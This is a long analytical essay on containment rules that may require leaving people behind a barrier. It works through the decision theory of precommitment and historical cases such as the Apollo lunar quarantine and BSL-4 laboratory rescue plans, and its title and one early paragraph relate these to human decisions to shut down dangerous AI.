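# Containment rules that require leaving people inside: whether they hold, and what they imply for shutting down dangerous AI

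## Why a containment plan may depend on a decision made beforehand

Containment means keeping a hazard on one side of a barrier, such as seawater or fire behind a hatch, a virus behind a laboratory wall or quarantine line, or an armed prisoner behind a locked door. Some containment plans work only if the people in charge keep the barrier closed while someone is still behind it. Suppose a ship has struck a rock and one compartment is filling with water. Standing orders require the officer on watch to shut the watertight door and leave it shut. The officer shuts it, and then hears four sailors knocking from the other side. A hundred more people are aboard. The person who wrote the orders did so ashore, without having to hear anyone knocking.

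Such orders require an officer to do something that he or she may find unbearable when the moment comes, so the people who write them try to settle the matter in advance. A precommitment is a decision, made beforehand and hard to reverse, about what to do when a given event occurs. The idea owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, describes the essence of such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". One of Schelling's examples is the time lock on a bank vault, which keeps a clerk from giving in to a robber at night because the clerk cannot open the vault before morning.

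"People inside" means those who are on the hazard's side of the barrier when it closes, or who directly bear the loss from closing it. The second sense matters for artificial intelligence. If a company kept a promise to halt a dangerous AI system, or a government carried out a plan to switch one off, people who depend on the system would bear the loss at once, even though nobody would be physically trapped.

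### When keeping the barrier closed saves more lives

Whether the officer ought to keep the door shut is, to begin with, a matter of arithmetic. Keep the barrier closed if

p × H > s × L

Here p is the chance that opening the barrier releases the hazard, H is the number of lives lost if it does, s is the increase in each insider's chance of survival if the barrier opens, and L is the number of insiders. The left side is the expected number of deaths caused by opening the barrier, and the right side is the expected number of lives saved.

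Suppose the four sailors have a 10% chance of living if the door stays shut and a 60% chance if the officer opens it. Then s is 0.5, and opening the door saves two lives on average. Suppose also that p, the chance that opening it sinks the ship and drowns the hundred people outside the compartment, is 5%. That is an average loss of five lives, more than the two saved, so the door should stay shut. Opening it would save more lives on average only if p were below 2%.

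Both p and s measure differences between opening the door and keeping it closed. If the bulkhead may give way whatever the officer does, only the extra risk from opening counts toward p. If the sailors can climb out through another hatch, or will die either way, s is close to zero and keeping the door closed does little harm. Any rescuers who would die in the attempt belong on the left side with the other losses. The least reliable number is usually p. Nobody standing in a flooding passage can tell a 2% risk from a 5% one, and an estimate engineers made ashore is reliable only to the extent that the flood they assumed resembles the real one.

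The inequality also assumes that lives can be added up, which some philosophers deny. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek imagines six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek rejects the common view that, special considerations apart, one ought to save the five. If he is right, the officer has no general duty to favor the larger number, and the inequality doesn't determine what the officer should do.

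A prior agreement is arguably one of the special considerations, and it supports the inequality without adding up other people's lives. Before the ship sails, none of the 104 people aboard knows who will be in the flooded compartment. In an accident of this kind, 3.6 of them die on average if the door stays shut, and 6.6 if it opens. Someone with an equal chance of being anywhere on the ship therefore faces a risk of death of about 3.5% under the strict rule and about 6.3% under the lenient one, and so has a selfish reason to accept the strict rule. But a stoker who spends every watch in the compartment that floods faces a 90% risk under the strict rule and 40% under the lenient one, and so has a selfish reason to reject the strict rule.

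### The pull toward opening the door

An officer who has done the calculation and accepts the result may still want to open the door. Albert Jonsen, a medical ethicist, named this pull the rule of rescue. *Bentham in a box* (Jonsen, 1986) describes a group assessing a life-saving medical technology. The evidence was leading to the conclusion that the technology was not worth its cost, but before the group could conclude this, its members felt that one must rescue the doomed, and the group favored the technology. *The rule of rescue* (McKie and Richardson, 2003) defines the rule as the imperative people feel to rescue identifiable individuals who face avoidable death.

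Jonsen noticed that the obstacle appears only when a decision becomes specific and explicit, not when life-and-death choices go unnoticed within a general policy. This partly explains why a harsh containment rule could be easy for a committee to write as general policy but hard to follow for the officer at the door, who is deciding about four people.

Schelling had drawn a similar contrast in a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, many people will send small donations. If a newspaper reports that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and a few more preventable deaths will follow, hardly anyone will give money. Norman Daniels points out in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* that a victim can be identified without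 being named, as long as a particular person is in trouble now. His example is Jessica McClure, who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. The corresponding statistical victims are the children who will fall into wells next year unless someone caps the wells better.

A knock on the door is enough to make the four identified victims. The officer may also know the names of all hundred people on the dry side. Those hundred are statistical victims only in the sense that each faces a 5% chance of drowning, while the four are drowning now.

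Most writing on the rule of rescue concerns money. *The Ethics of the Rule of Rescue* (2019) uses the example of trapped miners, for whom people spare no expense even though better safety measures might do more good for less. In containment, the rescue itself can also kill. *Pandemic Ethics*, on the public-health site JPHMP Direct, observes that people take costly rescue efforts for granted after a hurricane or a building collapse, even when those efforts put others at risk, and that controversy starts when someone wants to stop them. The urge to rescue is not uniform, though. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* reports experiments in which identifying a single victim had no effect on people's willingness to help, or reduced it.

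In Daniels's view, reasonable people can disagree about whether giving way to the pull is a mistake. We can represent this disagreement by multiplying the right side of the inequality by a weight w, which stands for the extra claim of people whose danger is visible. In the example, the door should stay shut if w is 1, and the officer should open it if w is above 2.5. Someone who sincerely believes that w is 3 should write a rule that lets the officer open the door, and an officer who then opens it is following the plan. The problem arises when the same person uses a weight of 1 when writing the rule ashore and 3 at the door.

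### New facts and changed feelings

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when its maker adopts it, but its maker prefers to drop it when the time comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time, and is free to reconsider, will generally not keep to the original plan, even if every expectation about future desires and means comes true. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate, for whom the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Anyone who gives extra weight to what is near in time will tend to abandon the plan as the date approaches.

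The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the typical pattern, in which a person prefers a large later reward to a small earlier one while both are distant, but reverses that preference when the small reward is near enough. The officer's case is only an analogy, since what has come near is a group of people rather than a reward. But it has the same structure if, when asked a month earlier about four sailors knocking on a door, the officer would have foreseen everything about the scene and still said to keep the door shut.

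Things are different if the officer learns something that changes one of the four numbers. Recognizing a friend's voice through the steel doesn't change any of them, but a report from an engineer might. Say the engineer reports that the pumps are holding and the risk of losing the ship is now 1%. Opening the door would then save two lives and lose an average of one. An officer who opened it would break the letter of the order, but there would be no time inconsistency, because the order's author would have wanted it opened given the same facts.

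Strotz took an epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has the crew bind him before they pass the Sirens and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They should trust the earlier one if the bound man only wants to hear more of the song, but the later one if he has spotted a reef.

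The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a person who badly wants to open a door has a motive to conclude that p has fallen. Schelling described something similar in bargaining, where a negotiator who has decided to give way needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that makes the concession consistent with it.

One remedy is to write a rule that says how to respond to foreseeable circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same course in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. Its example of the rigid kind is "no flood relief, period." A ship's order of the flexible kind could let the officer open the door if the water is below a painted line and the pumps are running. Such an order would still not cover circumstances its writers failed to foresee.

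A rigid order can therefore also lose lives, and the example lets us estimate how many. Opening the door without new facts loses three more lives on average than keeping it shut, since five are lost and two saved. Keeping it shut after the good news about the pumps loses one more than opening it. An order that nobody can override therefore saves lives overall if officers would otherwise open the door for bad reasons more than a third as often as they would for good ones. Theory does not help much in estimating how often people do either, so the estimate has to come from the historical record.

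People who foresee a weakness can sensibly bind themselves, but Strotz also allowed for a second strategy, in which they accept that they will disobey some plans and choose the best of those they will actually follow. A planner who doubts that any officer would leave four sailors to drown might write a rescue exemption, a clause that lets the barrier be opened to save a life, and then work on making the opening safer.

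That may be wiser than it looks, because a strict rule that officers half keep can be worse than one they keep fully or never apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God orders to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham may reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain, but that is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Similarly, an officer who shuts the door and relents ten minutes later has used up ten minutes of the sailors' time and let the water behind the door rise.

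### Hazards that cannot react and opponents who can

So far, the reason for a precommitment has been that the decision-maker may weaken later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that time inconsistency can arise even when nobody's feelings change. Their work won the 2004 Nobel prize in economics, and the prize committee's account that year treats time inconsistency as a problem that affects many policy decisions.

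Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, its best option is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build, and the government then protects them. If they had believed the government wouldn't protect them, they would have lived elsewhere. The government did what was best at every step and still got the outcome it least wanted.

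The mathematics behind the example compares two ways of choosing a policy over two periods. A policymaker who decides afresh in the second period takes everything people did in the first period as given. The best overall plan also accounts for people foreseeing the second-period policy and adjusting what they do in the first. The two methods give the same answer only if people don't adjust, or if their adjustment doesn't affect the policymaker's goal. Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as a game against rational agents rather than against nature.

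An officer's reputation for shutting doors does not deter a hazard such as seawater or a virus. An officer who weighs lives as the planner did, and who has time to think, will do at least as well by deciding on the spot with fresh information. The argument for binding the officer beforehand therefore rests on the risk that the officer will come to weigh lives differently or will judge badly under pressure.

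A precommitment against a reasoning opponent is meant instead to change what the opponent does. Prison officials who refuse to release anyone in exchange for a hostage hope that prisoners will see no point in taking one. Schelling noted that the person who makes this kind of threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. All the benefit comes from the opponent's belief in the threat, and the more certain the response is, the less likely it is to be needed.

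A deterrent rule has to be public, but a ship's order can work without being publicized. Opponents can see and exploit a rescue exemption in a deterrent rule, and Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment. An exemption in the ship's order does harm only when someone uses it badly. The ship's order is written for the moment when the compartment floods, but by the time a prisoner takes a hostage, the threat has already failed to deter that prisoner, and the main reason left for carrying it out is its effect on the next one.

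Real cases mix the two purposes more than this suggests, because the people inside can reason even when the hazard cannot. Sailors may take more risks below deck if they expect a rescue, much as people build on a flood plain when they expect levees. If they expect to be left inside, they may refuse the duty or run for the door while they are still needed at the pumps. Schelling's own work came to cover both purposes. His short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, traces the idea of commitment from bargaining and nuclear strategy to later work on how people manage themselves.

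For either purpose, it matters who can lift the commitment. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house. The bet doesn't reliably hold him to that limit, because the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to call it off. It only moves the negotiation to the third party. Similarly, if the captain can waive an order by telephone, the officer at the door will plead with the captain.

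### What to ask of each case

How much a historical case can show about all this depends on the answers to three questions.

A containment rule's reputation for severity is poor evidence that it required leaving people inside, since several well-known regimes had a written exemption for rescue. Where an exemption existed, a person who opened the barrier to save a life was obeying the rule, so the case is not evidence of whether people can keep a rule that forbids rescue.

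The argument from equal risk works only for people who knew the rule, accepted it, and had a fair chance of being on either side of the door. It is weaker for someone who had no real chance to refuse, and it fails for someone who never heard of the rule.

Another question is whether those in charge kept the barrier closed in a real emergency. If they opened it, it matters whether they had learned something new. If no emergency ever came, what that shows depends on the rule's purpose. An untested order against flooding gives no evidence about what an officer would do, but a hostage rule that nobody has challenged may have deterred every prisoner who considered taking hostages, or it may be that no prisoner wanted to try.

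## Apollo lunar quarantine, 1969 to 1971

When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, NASA isolated its three astronauts for about three weeks in case they had picked up an infection on the Moon. Some of the quarantine terms were severe, and some of the emergency plans were even more so. But NASA had also decided in writing to break the quarantine if someone inside was critically ill or injured.

### The fear of lunar microbes

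Back-contamination happens when organisms from another world are carried to Earth. In *Surprises From The Moon* (1969), the geneticist Joshua Lederberg recalled that serious scientific discussion of it began in 1958, just after Sputnik, with an article he wrote with Dean Cowie.

*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), by a federal archivist who once worked in NASA's quarantine laboratory, traces how concern about alien organisms reached the agency. An advisory board of the National Academy of Sciences raised the possibility of life on other bodies in 1960, and in 1962 it warned that alien organisms could be "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind". NASA took little notice until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the danger at a budget hearing in 1963. At a conference in July 1964, scientists and officials discussed how lunar organisms might kill outright, as measles and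 smallpox had killed peoples with no immunity, or multiply in Earth's gentler conditions and crowd out native life, as crab grass takes over a lawn.

Few people thought lunar organisms were likely to contaminate Earth. The Moon has no atmosphere and therefore no liquid on its surface, which Lederberg found a persuasive argument that the risk was zero. The chemist Edward Anders and several colleagues argued that meteor impacts had been knocking pieces of the Moon onto Earth for billions of years without catastrophe, and they offered to swallow lunar samples to prove the point. Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*, from June 1969, also reported the reply of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who doubted that organisms could survive the heat of such an impact. Sagan agreed that the odds were heavily against lunar life, but he wanted a strict quarantine because there was "an exceedingly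 small risk of possibly great harm".

The Public Health Service had legal power to keep infectious people out of the country. In 1965 one of its officials, James Goddard, warned that immigration officers would refuse to admit the astronauts unless NASA drastically changed its recovery plans. NASA gave way, and early in 1966 the government set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. Its members came from the health, agriculture and interior departments, the National Academy of Sciences, and NASA.

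The committee was weaker than it looked. Under an agreement of August 1967, the regulatory agencies promised not to take any action that might affect the lunar program, such as turning the astronauts away, unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was one of those agencies, so it could veto any such action. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, except where the safe conduct of the mission required it. Carter remarks that NASA could have interpreted this exception to cover almost anything it wanted to do to protect the crew or the spacecraft.

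### From the Pacific to Houston

Johnston, Dietlein and Berry (1975) explain the choice of a 21-day quarantine in *Biomedical Results of Apollo*, NASA's medical account of the program. Most disease agents on Earth that can invade a host produce visible symptoms within 21 days, so the committee asked for at least that long, counted from the crew's departure from the Moon. The committee was guessing how unknown organisms would behave based on known ones.

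The astronauts began taking precautions before they left the Moon, brushing the dust off their suits. On the way home they vacuumed the cabin while filters cleaned its air. After Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific on July 24, a swimmer in protective clothing briefly opened the hatch and passed in three isolation garments, coveralls with respirators that filtered the wearer's breath. The astronauts put them on and climbed out into a raft, where the swimmer wiped them down with disinfectant. A helicopter took them to the aircraft carrier *Hornet*, and they walked across the hangar deck into the Mobile Quarantine Facility, a converted travel trailer. Fans kept the air pressure in the trailer lower than outside, so air would leak in rather than out.

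A doctor and an engineer shared the trailer with the three astronauts. The ship carried it to Hawaii and a cargo plane flew it to Houston, where all five entered the Lunar Receiving Laboratory early on July 27.

A serious leak in the trailer at sea would have forced the *Hornet* to stay there for the whole quarantine period, confining its crew along with the astronauts. President Nixon, who was aboard to greet the astronauts, had a helicopter waiting to take him off if anyone detected a leak.

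The laboratory covered 83,000 square feet. Technicians handled the lunar rocks in a vacuum chamber and in sealed cabinets, using built-in gloves. The rooms around them formed a second barrier, also at low pressure, with filters on the exhaust air and steam treatment for liquid waste. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) describes the enclosed area as nominally a BSL-4 laboratory, the strictest class used for deadly agents today. Biologists in one part of the building exposed mice, fish, oysters and plants to Moon dust and watched for disease. The astronauts lived in another part with doctors, technicians, cooks and a public affairs officer, and had a small pharmacy and equipment for minor surgery.

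### Signed undertakings and a medical exemption

Technicians had to sign an agreement before working in the laboratory. It said that if they were exposed to lunar material and ordered into quarantine, they would not try to break out, and that if they died, their next of kin would not claim their bodies. In a biological catastrophe, according to Carter, armed guards would have sealed the building, and NASA might have buried it under dirt and concrete. Nobody wrote detailed procedures for this. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (2023), a study of the program by the historian Dagomar Degroot, also describes these plans as vague.

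NASA's written guidelines were much more lenient. The first was to assume that hazardous microorganisms existed on the Moon. The second was that preserving human life "should take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine". Planners applied the second to a spacecraft sinking after splashdown, a major fire in the laboratory's living quarters, and illness. Doctors were to treat serious cases inside as far as they could, but if an astronaut or support staff member had become critically ill or injured, "the quarantine would have been broken", as Johnston and colleagues put it, and the patient taken to the nearest suitable hospital. Compton (1989), in *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's official history of the lunar missions, adds that this held whether or not the doctors recognized the cause.

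The severe and lenient terms conflict less than they seem to. The technicians' promise restrained the people inside, but the exemption allowed those in charge to let them out. Keeping a dead body behind the barrier didn't cause anyone's death. Only sealing and burying the building might have meant abandoning living people, and nobody had worked out that contingency. NASA's written rules therefore didn't require anyone to leave people inside to die.

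NASA planned to open the quarantine area if someone inside developed a deadly illness, but outsiders could easily have assumed otherwise. Time's *Guard Against the Unknown*, written before the astronauts returned, reported that NASA had not revealed how it would respond to a strange illness in quarantine, and supposed that a disabling or deadly one would force the agency to consider more drastic measures.

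Degroot recounts that before the launch, Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal saw that the exemption would release the most dangerous lunar infections while containing milder ones. An astronaut made slightly ill by a lunar microbe would stay in quarantine, but NASA would take a gravely ill astronaut to a hospital.

### Opening the capsule at sea

The guideline about human life influenced the plan long before anyone was in danger. The obvious way to contain any contamination was to hoist the sealed spacecraft onto the ship with the astronauts inside, then let them out through a sealed tunnel. Compton reports that recovery managers refused because a dropped spacecraft could injure the crew. NASA already had reason to be careful at sea, since the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank. In October 1966 the agency found that no American aircraft carrier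 had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule with its crew in high seas.

The committee agreed to let the astronauts leave the spacecraft while it was still in the water. It had concluded that the spacecraft's air system would filter out microbes during the trip home, so only the astronauts themselves could still carry them, and they could wear isolation garments. The National Research Council points out that this reasoning discounted the lunar dust in the cabin.

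In 1968 the committee returned to the question and found another gap. The capsule would vent to the open air at about 10,000 feet on its way down. NASA concluded that an exhaust filter would weigh 30 pounds, which it considered too much. Deke Slayton, the director of flight crew operations, also maintained that filtering the exhaust while the capsule floated would raise carbon dioxide to dangerous levels, and would make the cabin unbearably hot in 10 to 12 minutes.

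Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, thought that venting and opening the spacecraft made the rest of the quarantine pointless. In March 1969 he wrote that the committee could not stop Apollo. The committee's chairman, David Sencer, sent NASA a formal protest on April 7, saying that the plan "violates the concept of containment". He then accepted the plan for the first mission because he considered the theoretical risk tolerable if the crew followed strict housekeeping procedures. The committee waived the filter requirement and approved the helicopter recovery by telephone on May 19, two months before the launch.

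Officials gave up the sealed capsule months and years ahead, not in a last-minute loss of nerve, and their reasons would still have applied on the day. They did so partly because the danger to the crew was definite, since a capsule can fall from a crane, while the danger to everyone else was hypothetical. With more time, NASA might have solved the engineering problems of the filter's weight and the shortage of suitable cranes, but President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade. Carter thinks that Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who prevented it.

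The substitute precautions worked poorly. When the Apollo 11 astronauts took off their isolation garments, they found salt water inside, which suggests the garments leaked. The garments were also extremely hot, so the crews of Apollo 12 and 14 wore lighter clothing and masks instead.

### Breaches in the laboratory

In December 1968, an inspection team led by the NASA manager John Hodge listed 140 deficiencies in the laboratory. During a full-scale rehearsal the following March, each of its individual laboratories had at least one break in containment. Hodge suggested testing the building with the agent of Q fever, a disease that incapacitates people for several days. NASA managers objected, and the committee also advised against it because the test might make much of Houston ill, so nobody ever tested the barrier with a live agent. Officials signed the last certificate of readiness less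 than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

Laboratory records list many failures after that. The dates below follow Degroot for Apollo 11 and the National Research Council for Apollo 12. Compton dates the July 31 glove failure to August 1 and the August 6 autoclave leak to August 5.

| Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| July 25, 1969 | Black dust covered the hand of a photo technician who was handling a film magazine from the lunar surface |
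| July 27 | A bag of lunar samples leaked, and a drain overflowed in the room meant for the spacecraft |
| July 28 | A glove tore on a cabinet holding quail |
| July 29–30 | Gas bubbled up through bathroom fixtures and drinking fountains |
| July 31 | Gloves on the vacuum chamber ruptured, and two technicians went into quarantine |
| August 2 | An instrument punctured another cabinet glove |
| August 3 | Pressures in the vacuum chamber suddenly equalized |
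| August 5 | Sewer lines bubbled in a men's lavatory, and doctors put three men under daily observation |
| August 6 | An autoclave, a machine that sterilizes with steam, sprayed four people with contaminated liquid, and they went into quarantine |
| December 2 | A cut glove exposed staff to Apollo 12 samples, and 11 people went into quarantine |

The autoclave leak was foreseeable. In a passage quoted by IFLScience, Degroot writes that tests had been finding critical problems with the autoclaves for almost a year and that federal officials had repeatedly asked for repairs.

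Johnston and colleagues acknowledge a few torn gloves and similar faults, but state that nothing compromised the containment of the crews, the samples or other exposed material. Richard Johnston was hardly a neutral judge, since he was the engineer NASA had assigned in 1969 to get the laboratory certified. Degroot says in *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

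Some of this disagreement is about what counts as containment. If a glove tears and the technician goes straight into quarantine, the outer barrier may still have worked. On this view, several entries in the table are near misses. But no outer barrier surrounded the capsule when it vented over the Pacific, or the astronauts when their garments leaked. These failures contradict NASA's claim, as does the National Research Council's review of the episode, two decades before Degroot. The review concluded that any lethal lunar microorganisms would have infected Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. It also found that many breaches in the laboratory went unreported, so the table is probably incomplete.

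Degroot's charge that NASA hid most of the 19 people in quarantine from the public seems less well supported. NASA may have tried to conceal them, but Time printed a count within days. Its August 1969 article *Terrestrial Troubles* reported that six unplanned arrivals had brought the number in quarantine to 23, and that ten contamination alarms had sounded, most of them false.

The spill of December 2 led to the only recorded case of real resistance to the rule against leaving. Eleven people went into the crew quarters, which then overflowed. Others who had been exposed ran from the area before guards arrived to enforce the quarantine. Staying would have meant little worse than days of boredom in a crowded building, and most of the scientists thought the Moon was sterile, so their flight is weak evidence of how people behave when they believe in the danger. It does show that a promise made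 beforehand and backed by guards can fail even when it is easy to keep.

Nobody in quarantine became critically ill, so NASA never had to use the medical exemption. Compton records that the Apollo 11 crew left four hours before their scheduled release at 1 a.m. on August 11, after their last examinations. In January 1970 the committee recommended ending crew quarantine because two missions had produced no sign of life. The Academy's board wanted to keep it for Apollo 13, because that mission was going to a different kind of terrain. After Apollo 13 failed to land, NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, whose crew would drill for a deep sample, and then revoked it in April 1971.

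### How small the danger had to be

We can use the inequality from the previous section to see how small the danger had to be for the exemption to make sense. Suppose that one astronaut is dying, and that treatment in a hospital would raise the chance of survival by 0.5. About 3.6 billion people were alive at the time. If an escaped lunar organism would kill all of them, opening the door is defensible only if

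p × 3,600,000,000 < 0.5 × 1

so p has to be below about 1.4 in 10 billion.

NASA had given Congress much higher figures. George Mueller, the head of its office for crewed flight, testified in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million. At a later hearing on the same year's budget, he put it at one in a billion. If we take those numbers as p, opening the door would kill 36 people on average at the first figure and 3.6 at the second, to save half a life. Sagan told *Time* that one might be 99% sure Apollo 11 would bring back no lunar organisms, but that the remaining 1% was too much to be complacent about. He was speaking loosely, and about organisms of any kind rather than deadly ones. Still, estimates that range from one in a hundred to one in a billion are a weak basis for a rule that depends on the tenth decimal place of p.

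The exemption looks easier to justify if the organism would have been less deadly. At a death rate of 1%, H falls to 36 million and the limit on p rises to 1.4 in 100 million, which is above both of Mueller's figures. The exemption looks harder to justify if we count the future generations who would never be born if everyone alive died.

The exemption also looks better because the quarantine leaked. The p in the inequality is only the extra risk from opening the door. Suppose there was a 90% chance that any lunar organism had already escaped, at sea or through the laboratory's plumbing. Taking a patient to hospital would then add only a tenth of the original risk. Mueller's lower figure would give a p of 1 in 10 billion, just inside the limit. This is an odd defense, since it works only to the extent that the rest of the quarantine had failed.

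All of this applies to a patient with a broken leg or a burst appendix, whose condition is no evidence of a lunar disease. An unexplained illness would be evidence of one. Suppose that a healthy astronaut has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling critically ill for no apparent reason during those three weeks, and a 1 in 2 chance if a deadly lunar organism is aboard. Such an illness would then make the organism about 5,000 times more probable than before. Mueller's one in a billion would become 1 in 200,000, and opening the door would kill 18,000 people on average. Even if 90% of the damage was already done and the organism would kill only 1% of humanity, opening the door would still kill 18 people on average. The exact numbers are invented, but they would have to be very different for opening the door to save lives on average.

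Moving a patient from quarantine to a hospital would probably have helped least when the patient posed the greatest danger to others. A surgeon in Houston could do a great deal for a burst appendix, but nobody in 1969 had a treatment for a lunar infection.

A better medical exemption would have let out patients with a known, noninfectious condition and kept in those with an unexplained one, while bringing more doctors and equipment to them. The actual exemption made no such distinction, although the committee's own rules for ending the quarantine did. Under those rules, an astronaut could go home if doctors attributed a change in his health to a familiar cause, but an unexplained change went to a medical team for a decision.

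### Why so few people objected

Compton notes in passing that the exemption meant accepting a risk to the Earth rather than sacrificing an astronaut, and that nobody seems to have contested this. He suggests this may show how people really perceived the risk from "moon bugs".

This reading has plenty of support. Martin Alexander, a Cornell microbiologist, told *Time* that he had heard people in the program say, "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?"

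Christopher Kraft, who ran NASA's flight control, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". The National Research Council found that many of the laboratory's scientists and technicians thought the risk negligible and resented the inconvenience. In a June 1969 letter to NASA's administrator, Elliott Levinthal of Stanford (not the Levinthal who worked with Sagan on the hospital problem) wrote that the effectiveness of protocols against back-contamination depends on a widespread and well-founded belief in the risk (Levinthal 1969).

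But disbelief can't be the whole explanation. If Degroot is right, Sagan and Cyrus Levinthal did object. The committee also shared responsibility for the guidelines with NASA, and some of its members took the danger seriously enough to fight for years over the capsule. They may have let the exemption pass because they had already lost that fight and NASA had a veto. Or they may have thought that an exemption for a rare medical emergency hardly mattered when the spacecraft was going to vent into the open air anyway.

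Lederberg offered a different explanation the day before the splashdown. He wrote that an effective quarantine against a real danger of global infection would require readiness to sacrifice the astronaut or send him back, and that both were "unthinkable". The whole program therefore rested on the conclusion that there was no risk. In a letter, Lederberg called a manned mission "fundamentally incompatible with effective quarantine". Compton suggests that people allowed the rescue because they did not believe in the danger. On Lederberg's account, they would have allowed it anyway, and a crewed landing could go ahead only if they judged that there was no danger.

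The difference matters for any later plan because, if Compton is right, people who believed in a real danger would have written a stricter rule, whereas if Lederberg is right, they would either have written the same rule or not flown. Apollo can't settle this, because hardly anyone involved believed the danger was large. The official reasoning slightly supports Lederberg. NASA held that the risk was high enough to justify a quarantine program, with a laboratory that cost $15.8 million, but not high enough to justify one avoidable death. At Mueller's odds, those two views are hard to reconcile if NASA was simply weighing expected losses, and easier to understand as a case of the rule of rescue.

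### Samples from Mars

The same questions arise for rocks brought back from Mars, where life is more plausible than on the Moon. In 1969, Lederberg advised learning much more from instruments on the planet before designing precautions for samples or people. The National Research Council was more hopeful in 2002, largely because robots would collect the first samples. It thought a truly rigorous quarantine should be possible with no astronauts to protect and no deadline like Kennedy's. It recommended that managers not have the power to overrule planetary protection for operational convenience, and that staff understand the reasons for the quarantine, since orders alone had not been enough in Houston. By 2020, planners were considering automatic sealing and welding to put three or four layers of containment around the samples.

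Removing the astronauts solves the problem of the floating capsule, but a laboratory on Earth for Martian samples would still have technicians inside. Everyone quarantined because of the 1969 breaches was a member of the ground staff. The laboratory's managers would still have to decide what to do if a technician fell gravely ill for no apparent reason.

Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a 2026 proposal from a biologist who specializes in invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist, who want NASA to build a "lunar biocontainment facility". Samples would go there before coming to Earth. According to EarthSky, the aim is to keep unknown organisms physically apart from Earth's biosphere until scientists know whether they are dangerous. If machines did all the work, nobody would be inside the facility, so nobody would have to promise in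 advance to keep people shut in.

That would not help with astronauts returning from Mars. One plan described in Scientific American would bring both astronauts and samples to an isolation facility on Earth with BSL-4 capability. Its managers would need a rule for an astronaut who becomes critically ill inside, and the Apollo exemption is the only precedent from an actual return.

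## Maximum-containment laboratories

Scientists in BSL-4 laboratories study viruses, such as Ebola, that often kill the people they infect, and many of these viruses have no vaccine or treatment. Under the emergency plans for these laboratories, staff are still expected to bring an injured colleague out. The plans restrict how people leave and who may go in to fetch them.

### How the laboratory keeps viruses in

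Maximum-containment laboratories come in two designs. In a cabinet laboratory, scientists reach into sealed cabinets through built-in gloves, as technicians in Houston did to handle Moon rocks. In a suit laboratory, they work in the same room as the infected animals and wear one-piece suits. A hose supplies each suit with clean air at a higher pressure than the room's, so if the suit tears, air flows out and keeps the room's air from getting in.

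Fans keep the laboratory itself at low pressure, as they did in the Apollo trailer. Exhaust air passes through two fine filters, and a separate system sterilizes liquid waste before it reaches the sewer. The doors have inflatable seals, and an interlock stops anyone from opening both doors of the exit shower at once.

To leave, a worker disinfects the suit's gloves, closes the inner doors, unplugs the air hose, steps into the shower room and waits for the door to seal. Nozzles spray the suit with disinfectant while the worker scrubs it, then rinse it with water. At the Galveston laboratory described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Keeping Cool in the Hot Zone* (2008), this takes eight minutes. The worker then takes off the suit, checks the gloves for moisture, a sign of a leak, undresses, and washes in an ordinary shower. A healthy person probably needs about 15 minutes to get out.

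The chemical shower protects people outside from virus on a worker's suit, but not from virus already in the worker's blood. Airborne virus may threaten the neighborhood less than people imagine. A Galveston researcher told the magazine that a virus particle shot out of the laboratory's chimneys "would survive maybe six inches". An infected worker who goes home is a more plausible way for the virus to get out.

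### When a worker collapses inside

If a scientist collapses in Boston University's BSL-4 suite, a colleague there calls a control center, which alerts an emergency team, according to the university's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratory Comprehensive Emergency Management Plan* (2024). Researchers and animal-care staff already in the suite carry out the rescue without waiting for that team, and the university calls in more BSL-4 workers if necessary.

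The reason, according to Boston University's *BSL-4 Training Plan* (2014), is that help may take some time to arrive because rescuers first have to put on suits. The university therefore counts everyone who works in the suite as a first responder and trains them in CPR and defibrillator use. They practice in a mock laboratory, where the exercises include a punctured suit, the loss of backup air and a worker who is down.

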